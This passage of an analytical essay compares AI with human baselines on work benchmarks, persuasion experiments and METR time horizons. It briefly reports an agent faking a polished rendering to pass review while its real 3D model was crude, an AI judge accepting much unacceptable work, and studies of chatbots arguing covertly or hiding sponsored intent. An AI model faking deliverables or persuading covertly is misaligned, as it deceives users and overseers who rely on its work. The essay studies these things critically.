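Multiplying per-task success rates roughly reproduces the gap between the two tests. The average Remote Labor Index project takes people about four times as long as the average GDPval task. If each project were four such tasks in a row, GPT-5 would complete 0.39⁴, or 2.3%, of the projects. Its actual score was 1.7%.

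This agreement is probably a coincidence. If length were the main problem, agents would fail more often on longer projects, but the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. On GDPval, however, win rates fell as tasks got longer. The hours a project takes a human may also be a poor measure of its number of steps, since a long project can consist of one skill used over and over. Still, the Center's result is evidence against assuming that each extra hour adds another chance to fail in every project.

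The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents failed at transcribing music and at trying out a fast-moving game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index has much more design, video and 3D work. Part of the gap between the two tests therefore comes from the choice of domains, and would remain even if every project were as short as a GDPval task.

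Larger projects also include work that single deliverables leave out, such as making the parts fit together. In the 2025 tests, 15% of the agents' results had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one 3D view to the next, though each view might have passed on its own. Machine translation had the same problem in 2018, when a system gave one app three different names within an article.

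The pass marks differ too, but for these two tests the difference probably works in the opposite direction. On GDPval, a usable deliverable that is slightly worse than the professional's counts as a loss. On the Remote Labor Index, it can pass if it satisfies the brief equally well and a reasonable client would accept it. The pass mark better explains the low scores on DAYJOB's tax assignments. It can also change which AI ranks first. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Opus 5.5 narrowly beat Fable 5.2 in head-to-head comparisons, by 1,800 points to 1,785, but Fable met the written requirements more often (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, pairing new, record-high benchmarks*).

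### When errors can be repaired

The 60% for ten steps assumes that failures are independent and that nobody fixes them. But failures often occur together, for example when an agent can't use a program that several steps require. If each of the ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of finishing could be anywhere from 50%, if no project had more than one failure, to 95%, if all the failures fell in the same 5% of projects.

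Repairs can make an even bigger difference. Suppose an agent checks each of ten steps, retries once whenever it notices a failure, and has the same 95% chance of success on the retry.

| Share of failures noticed | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

Some evidence suggests that checking helps. On the Remote Labor Index, results improved when a separate AI reviewed each deliverable like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them. The share of attempts in which it looked at its own pages and slides rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

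But an AI that checks work may have the same weaknesses as the AI that did it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and tuned it on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. These totals imply that the judge rejected at least 81% of the unacceptable work, so it would be useful for sending drafts back, but also that at least 65% of the work it accepted was unacceptable. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude. Catching this meant opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are still bad at.

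Trying again also works only if the failure was a slip. An agent that doesn't know how to model a ring will probably fail again, however clearly a critic describes the problem. The repair table therefore applies best to work the agent can usually do, and the plain multiplication is more accurate where errors are hard to see or the agent lacks the skill.

### Occupations

An occupation is an even larger unit of work. *Superhuman?* distinguishes AI that beats an average expert at one well-defined task from AI that beats them at every task in their job. When the essay appeared, AI had probably reached the first level in parts of medicine, law and consulting, but had not reached the second in any occupation.

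High scores on the tests above wouldn't settle whether it has done so since. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on both improve. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do all the work of a profession. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which many jobs require every day.

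For whole occupations, much of the evidence consists of forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help, and, in a separate question, when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. For both questions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore roles such as juror, where being human is itself an advantage.

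| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

The dates 2047 and 2116 are the years in which the average of the researchers' probability estimates reaches 50%, not the median researcher's answers.

The 69-year gap is odd because occupations consist largely of tasks. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The two dates give very different impressions, but *Superhuman?* quotes 2047 without mentioning 2116.

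The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is unlikely to be a fluke of one survey. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers, who also expected the automation of all occupations much later than that of tasks, with a 50% chance within 122 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. In the question about tasks, they told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but they didn't do so in the question about occupations. Researchers who feared a war or another catastrophe might therefore have given later dates for occupations. But to move the 50% date by 69 years, they would have had to think such a disruption quite likely.

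Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. The cost and limitations of robots could delay full automation. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. At that rate, machines would not do every task more cheaply than humans by 2047, so researchers who gave early dates may not have been thinking of physical work.

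However, the survey also asked which existing occupation would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77) and healthcare (56). If physical work explained most of the gap, trades such as plumbing should have been near the top.

I find the order of the questions a more convincing explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This draws attention to the hardest cases, which can greatly lengthen a forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey in which the median forecast gave even odds of AI being able to do 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. "Every task" logically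 includes the hardest tasks too, but a respondent who hasn't just thought of the hardest job may read it as closer to "nearly every task".

The wording of a question can easily shift forecasts like these. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the year by which AI would have a given probability of surpassing humans at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away. When they asked for the probability by a given year instead, it was 34 years away. They used both versions for tasks and for occupations, so this difference in wording doesn't explain the gap between the task and occupation forecasts.

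Some respondents may also have answered as if the question were about adoption, despite the instructions. Imagining a machine doing a task is easy, but imagining that nobody works as a surgeon any more means thinking about hospitals, laws and patients too. The survey can't show how many people read the question this way.

The forecasts are also old for such a fast-moving field. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. The researchers answered two years before the Remote Labor Index existed, and the best score on it has since risen from 2.5% to 41.3%.

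## Persuasion: how much of the advantage is speed

The accounting study measured speed and quality separately, so an accountant who took three hours to produce a table got the same quality marks as one who produced the same table in one hour. In a conversation, speed can affect the quality score, because the other person won't wait long for a reply. A 2026 comparison of AI with expert persuaders tested how much of AI's lead came from speed.

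### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, registered their plans before collecting data. In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the policy, without being told which it was. Afterwards they rated the policy again.

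A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is their participants' final agreement minus the control group's, in points, after adjusting for initial opinions.

The human baseline rose in stages:

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
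| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in four rounds of the same task. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the policies for the experiments, picking positions they expected to argue well.

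The pay was high enough to make people try. In every group except the ordinary people, the four best persuaders won between £250 and £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which rose with their effect relative to the AI's. Canvassers got no such bonus but earned £140 an hour. By STREAM's standards for human baselines, this is a strong test, and much better documented than Mercor's study of accountants.

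The AI side consisted of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. It led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, so no reweighting of the policies would put the humans ahead. It also led every individual. The best human estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI in the same experiments. That estimate comes from a statistical model that pulls each person's result towards their group's average, which makes outliers less likely. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had equalled the AI.

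After the debaters lost to the AI, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them talk to the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

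### Slowing the AI down

Before coaching, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words. The AI produced 294 words in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply of that length would take nearly nine minutes, more than half of a typical conversation.

In the experiment with the coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 51 words. Its lead over the debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The interval excludes any lead close to the original 4.1 points, so this is stronger evidence of a tie than Microsoft's definition of parity required.

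How much of the advantage is speed therefore depends on the human baseline. The slowed AI's effect was about 9.7 points, the same as the coached debaters'. Subtracting the other groups' effects gives a rough idea of how it would have done against them:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead at its own speed | AI's lead at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 | about 5.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | about 2.8 |
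| Tournament winners | 5.6 | about 2.5 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | about 1.4 |
| Coached elite debaters | 4.1 | 0.0 |

Only the last row comes from a direct test, since the other groups took part in different experiments. On these estimates, speed and length account for about 40% of the AI's lead over ordinary people, about half of its lead over canvassers and all of its lead over coached debaters. This suggests that an AI that wrote no faster than a person would still be more persuasive than ordinary people and canvassers.

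The test changed only the AI's side, and it changed delay and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Human persuaders could not paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of their messages but also slowed them down. Many campaigns could give their staff prepared answers. An experiment that let human persuaders use prepared answers would show whether they can match the AI at its usual message length as well as at their own.

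### Why more text persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the amount of information in each conversation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Participants who talked to the slowed AI gave ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more humanlike.

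Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation among a handful of group averages, so it would look strong even if something else common in long messages caused part of the effect. The slowed AI provides better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to it, but it too differed in more than the number of claims.

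The tie suggests that the number of claims alone does not explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. They were as persuasive as an AI that made about 12 claims in slightly shorter messages. The debaters evidently persuaded people more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better claims or by responding more closely to what the other person had written.

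A claim also counts whether or not it is true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg led, tested several persuasion strategies on British adults. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, information-dense arguments were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Judging which persuader leaves people better informed would require a separate score for accuracy.

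### Whether speed counts as quality

On one reading, speed is part of being better at persuasion. The newsletter Import AI calls the limits on the AI "artificial constraints" and the overall result definitive. A charity choosing between an AI and a team of canvassers for its online chat has no reason to make the AI wait 92 seconds, and neither does a fraudster. Similarly, chess players accept a program's wins even though it calculates more positions than they can. On this reading, the question is who changes more minds in a text conversation when each side works at its natural pace, and the AI leads the best people tested by about 4 points.

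The other reading treats speed as a separate quality, to report alongside the quality of the argument, as Burnell and colleagues do with their ten faculties. The question is then whether the AI argues better than people when both can say about the same amount. It didn't argue better than the coached debaters. The slowed test gives little support for the idea that AI had found arguments that champion debaters couldn't think of, or understood people more deeply, as someone who read only the headline might suppose.

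The second question also has practical uses, because many settings limit how much anyone can say, such as a debate with equal speaking time or a text message that has to be short. Speech also imposes a limit. People read much faster than they type, so a faster writer can say more in a text conversation. But a listener can follow only so many words a minute, however quickly the AI composes them, and people talk much faster than the debaters typed. The result at human speed may therefore be a better guide to how persuasive an AI would be on a phone call, although voice, manner and interruptions also matter there.

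An accountant can usually make up for slowness by working longer, but in persuasion the listener sets the deadline, and a persuader who takes nine minutes over each reply will probably lose them. Because speed limits what a person can achieve here, leaving it out would understate the AI's practical advantage, while counting it without saying so would overstate the AI's skill. Publishing both leads, 4.1 points and 0.0, avoids both errors. A fuller study would test several speeds and plot a score curve for each side.

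### Donations and debates

All these results concern opinions in one kind of conversation. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes persuasion as a "loose family of abilities" that also includes building relationships, holding attention, influencing crowds and deceiving people.

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. In the results published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. This is the basis for the claim that AI was nearly three times as effective.

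The multiple is less certain than the gap because it divides by the canvassers' effect, which could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0 to 12.8 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence has a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 15.1. Like the Atari scores, the multiple also leaves out the baseline, which here is what the control group gave. If people in that group gave 40 pence, the AI's participants would have given about 57 pence and the canvassers' about 46, so the charity would receive 23% more from the AI, rather than almost three times as much.

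This experiment did not include a slowed AI, so nobody knows how much of the lead came from speed. Information may also matter less here. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways to encourage giving that the researchers asked about, and the largest difference was in getting people to make concrete plans to give.

In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts in the Oxford style, and independent raters judged the anonymised texts. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th of 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than people on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on most points of substance, including how convincing it was. A reader who saw only this study would conclude that AI was one of the better debaters, but not the best.

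Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used a weaker human baseline in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. This result is useful to a campaign deciding how to divide its budget, but it provides little evidence of how AI would do against a skilled person in conversation, because an advertisement can't answer objections.

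### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to hidden influence in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

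| Condition | Change in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 21 points here measure how many people would answer a yes/no question differently. They are not comparable with the effects of 5 to 14 points in the debater experiments, which were measured on a scale of agreement, because agreement can rise without anyone changing sides.

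Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The result shows that success in such a conversation doesn't carry over to covert argument, but the two conditions differed in more than secrecy. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, so it may have had few chances, and users had no reason to give the topic their full attention.

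Secrecy probably makes persuasion less effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots promote sponsored products to shoppers. When the researchers had warned people in advance and the chatbot labelled the products as sponsored, 55.5% chose one. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, 40.7% did. Secrecy seems to rule out some of the most effective ways to persuade.

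The eight-week study had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show that people are better at covert persuasion. A colleague who made occasional remarks about the same policy for eight weeks might achieve just as little.

### Getting people to listen

Outside an experiment, a persuader also has to get a reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that in one campaign for the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbots. If those who replied moved by 13 points, about the AI's effect in the experiments, the average over everyone targeted would be 0.2 points. A canvasser with the measured effect of 6.9 points would match that by getting just over 3% of people to talk. An AI can contact far more people, so the comparison would be different per hour or per pound.

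Tadepalli concludes that the experimental results don't translate into persuasion in the real world. The low reply rate supports this for unsolicited messages. Other parts of the argument are weaker. For example, Tadepalli cites the fact that Republicans did most of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and still did worse than the polls predicted. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the effect of advertisements doesn't show how well AI persuades people in conversation.

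AI's price advantage is also reduced because campaigns have to pay to find people willing to talk to it, even if the conversation itself costs almost nothing. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning.

### What the experiments left out

Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested persuasion face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text, though many people would expect humans to do better in person. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), reports a voice experiment in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the results varied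 with the topic and the person.

The two studies also didn't measure high-stakes decisions, such as a large regular donation, or the effect of many openly persuasive conversations with the same AI. The effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their own participants again in September 2026, months after the conversations, the effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and humans, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

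Finally, the human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A friend or a family doctor may need only a few words because the listener already has reasons to believe them. Supplying more facts per minute might make little difference in that case.

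## Software tasks: one dataset, several measures of human level

Someone who knows the code can repair a program in less time. This affects the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, because it rates software tasks by how long they take people. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, designed it to track the length of task that AI can complete. Many people also use it to judge how close AI is to human level, but the same test results give GPT-5 a horizon of 26 minutes, 2.3 hours or 4.5 hours, depending on the required success rate.

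### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, which takes a person eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster. A computer scores every task.

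METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the longer tasks, and its own staff did those that take under a minute. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts only. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI system attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

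ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. The left side is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. That happens when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, *b*, is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. For GPT-5, *h* is 137 minutes and *b* is 0.58.

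The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

To stop groups of similar tasks from dominating the result, METR gives each task in a group of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*. A group of nine therefore counts three times as much as a single task, instead of nine times.

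### The latest horizons and what they mean

In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By then, METR's test was running out of hard tasks. METR had just raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger set nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

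METR added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

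The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the usual margin of error at a factor of about two in each direction, and said it was larger for the newest models. With a factor of two, an estimate of 40 hours could mean anything from 20 to 80 hours. But at the current pace, a factor of two is less than four months of progress.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. The topics were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar material, even by accident. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, which would reduce a 12-hour horizon to about seven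 hours. Its high scores on the public tasks appeared legitimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks errors in them may have inflated the leading models' 50% horizons, and that a correction could lower these by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible. Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect and makes the horizons too short. Suppose two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after six. METR would rate it as a two-hour task, although the geometric mean for all three would be at least 2.9 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change how fast they improve.

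In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for a task, not how long the AI works on its own. An AI that completes the task is usually several times faster. Nearly all the tasks involve software, so the horizon doesn't cover all intellectual work that takes a person two hours.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average over tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for those, even though its average over all the tasks in this range was about 50%.

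The unit of comparison also limits what counts as a long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a long task, later steps have to depend on earlier ones, as in tracking down a series of faults where each repair reveals the next.

### Comparing AI with the people METR tested

A time horizon set at a fixed 50% success rate measures AI against how long tasks take people, but it doesn't compare AI's success rate with theirs. METR had recorded how often the people it tested succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis on the online forum LessWrong, uses those records to define the horizon instead as the longest task at which an AI system is at least as reliable as those people.

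To calculate it, the analysis takes the logistic curve fitted to people's success and finds where it crosses the AI's. Write *x* for log₂ *t*, the number of doublings from a one-minute task, and *a* for the log-odds of success on a one-minute task. Each curve is then a straight line, *a* − *bx*. The AI's line meets the human line when

*a*₁ − *b*₁*x* = *a*₂ − *b*₂*x*, so *x* = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) ÷ (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

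The crossing point is the AI's lead on one-minute tasks divided by how much of that lead it loses with each doubling.

GPT-5 has an *a* of 4.1 and people have 2.55, so GPT-5 starts with a lead of 1.55. Its log-odds fall by 0.58 with each doubling of task length and people's fall by 0.39, so the lead shrinks by 0.19 each time. The lead reaches zero after about eight doublings, at 269 minutes (4.5 hours) when calculated from unrounded figures. At that length, both succeed about 36% of the time. GPT-5 is more reliable than METR's testers on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

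GPT-5's human-relative horizon is twice its 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. The people's own 50% horizon is only 98 minutes, so GPT-5 had already passed them on that measure.

The choice of measure has an even larger effect on the trend. For models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (late 2025), the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months and the human-relative horizon every 1.9 months. If each trend continued, AI would reach a one-month horizon in November 2030 by the first measure and in December 2026 by the second.

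The models and their results are the same in both cases, so the faster doubling doesn't show that AI was improving faster. Some of it arises because the formula divides a model's lead by the amount of lead it loses each time task length doubles. If GPT-5 lost 0.17 per doubling instead of 0.19, its horizon would grow by about one doubling. With the same starting lead, an equal improvement, from 0.05 to 0.03, would add about 21 doublings. Steady improvement in how well models maintain their lead as tasks get longer therefore makes the human-relative horizon grow faster and faster.

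### Why the crossing point can jump

The gap between the two measures was extreme for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice GPT-5's, while its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The analysis warns against taking the second figure seriously.

Opus 4.5's log-odds of success fall by 0.40 with each doubling of task length, and people's fall by about 0.38, so the two lines are almost parallel. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and slope imply a lead over people of about 0.72 in log-odds on one-minute tasks. The table shows where the lines would cross if Opus 4.5 started with the same lead but lost it at different rates.

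| Lead lost per doubling | Length at which people catch up |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.05 | 15 days |
| 0.03 | 32 years |
| 0.02 | about 130,000 years |
| 0 | Never |

Nobody can measure these slopes accurately enough to choose between the last few rows. METR also had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so the crossing point depends on extending both curves far past the data. At the crossing point, both curves predict almost no successes.

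The difference in success rates at each length is much more stable. These are approximate values from the fitted curves:

| Length of task | People | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% | 33% |

On these figures, Opus 4.5 leads the people at every task length in the table, so no mix of those lengths would put the people ahead. A small error in either slope would hardly change this, although it could move the crossing point by thousands of years. GPT-5 is ahead on short tasks and behind on long ones, so whether it leads overall depends on the mix.

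A larger change to the human figures does reverse the result. METR suspects that better-paid people would have done better on long tasks, so the analysis also tries a baseline in which people complete half of all 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, which flattens their curve. Opus 4.5's horizon then falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 39.4 minutes. With the original baseline, Opus 4.5's horizon was about a billion times longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

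The four marks give these horizons for two of the models, with GPT-5's last figure calculated from the same formula:

| Mark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success | 26 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 50% success | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours |
| People's measured success | 4.5 hours | about 840,000 years |
| People's success if they completed half of 16-hour tasks | about 29 minutes | 36 minutes |

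The 36-minute figure is probably too low. The analysis holds people's success rate on one-minute tasks fixed and flattens the whole curve, so an assumption about 16-hour tasks also raises people's success rate on one-hour tasks, from 57% to about 74%. But METR's concerns about pay apply mainly to long tasks. At one hour, Opus 4.5 would trail people by only about three percentage points, so passing the 36-minute mark makes little practical difference.

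### Whether people's failures should count

METR has good reasons to distrust its human failure rates. It paid people bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so they could earn more by guessing or by giving up early and moving on to another task. Some lacked the right expertise, and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. Of roughly 460 attempts at the main set of longer tasks, 286 succeeded. People were paid for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected them to have a horizon of about eight hours. They consider the measured figure of about 1.5 hours artificially low.

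Someone who abandons a task because another one pays better is responding to the payment scheme, which shows very little about whether people can do the task. Counting this as a human failure makes AI look better, as a flat fee might have done in the accounting study.

But according to the analysis, nobody has shown that people can complete half of the tasks at every length. People's success rate also falls as tasks get longer, and their curve puts it at about 3% for a month-long task, counting all the hours in the month. For a working month of 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues use in their forecasts, the curve gives about 7%. Forecasters who wait for AI to complete half of all month-long tasks before calling it human-level may therefore be asking for more than people can do.

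The month-long software projects that people routinely complete may be long only because they have many manageable parts, whereas METR's longer tasks may also be harder in themselves. The analysis suggests that extending METR's trend might lead to tasks more like proving a difficult theorem than building an ordinary program. Most people would fail at those even with a month to work on them.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives evidence that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. One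 possible reason that length matters so little for short tasks is that people spend 25% to 75% of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, according to Kwa and colleagues, so much of the recorded length would have little to do with difficulty.

Tasks of the same length can also vary widely in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. An AI with an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task may average much lower across all one-hour tasks, because the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. This matters most to users who need reliable results across a range of work.

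I think the two horizons are useful for different purposes. A company that needs work to succeed at least half the time can use the 50% horizon without knowing how people would do. Someone who claims that AI has surpassed people has to compare AI's success rate with theirs, which the 50% horizon doesn't do. The analysis is right about this, but the available human baseline is too weak to support its projections. It predicted that AI would pass METR's measured testers at all task lengths by September 2026, and would pass people who complete 80% of 16-hour tasks by April 2027, but nobody has measured people who perform at that higher level.

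The weaker human baselines matter less with the newest models. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, its curve implies a success rate above 50% on 16-hour tasks, which would beat even the stronger human baseline that Opus 4.5 fell short of. It might still trail people who succeed 80% of the time. Its 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours if, as with the early models, it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR could estimate the human success rate more precisely by paying people well for finishing long tasks and letting those who gave up try again.

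### People who know the code

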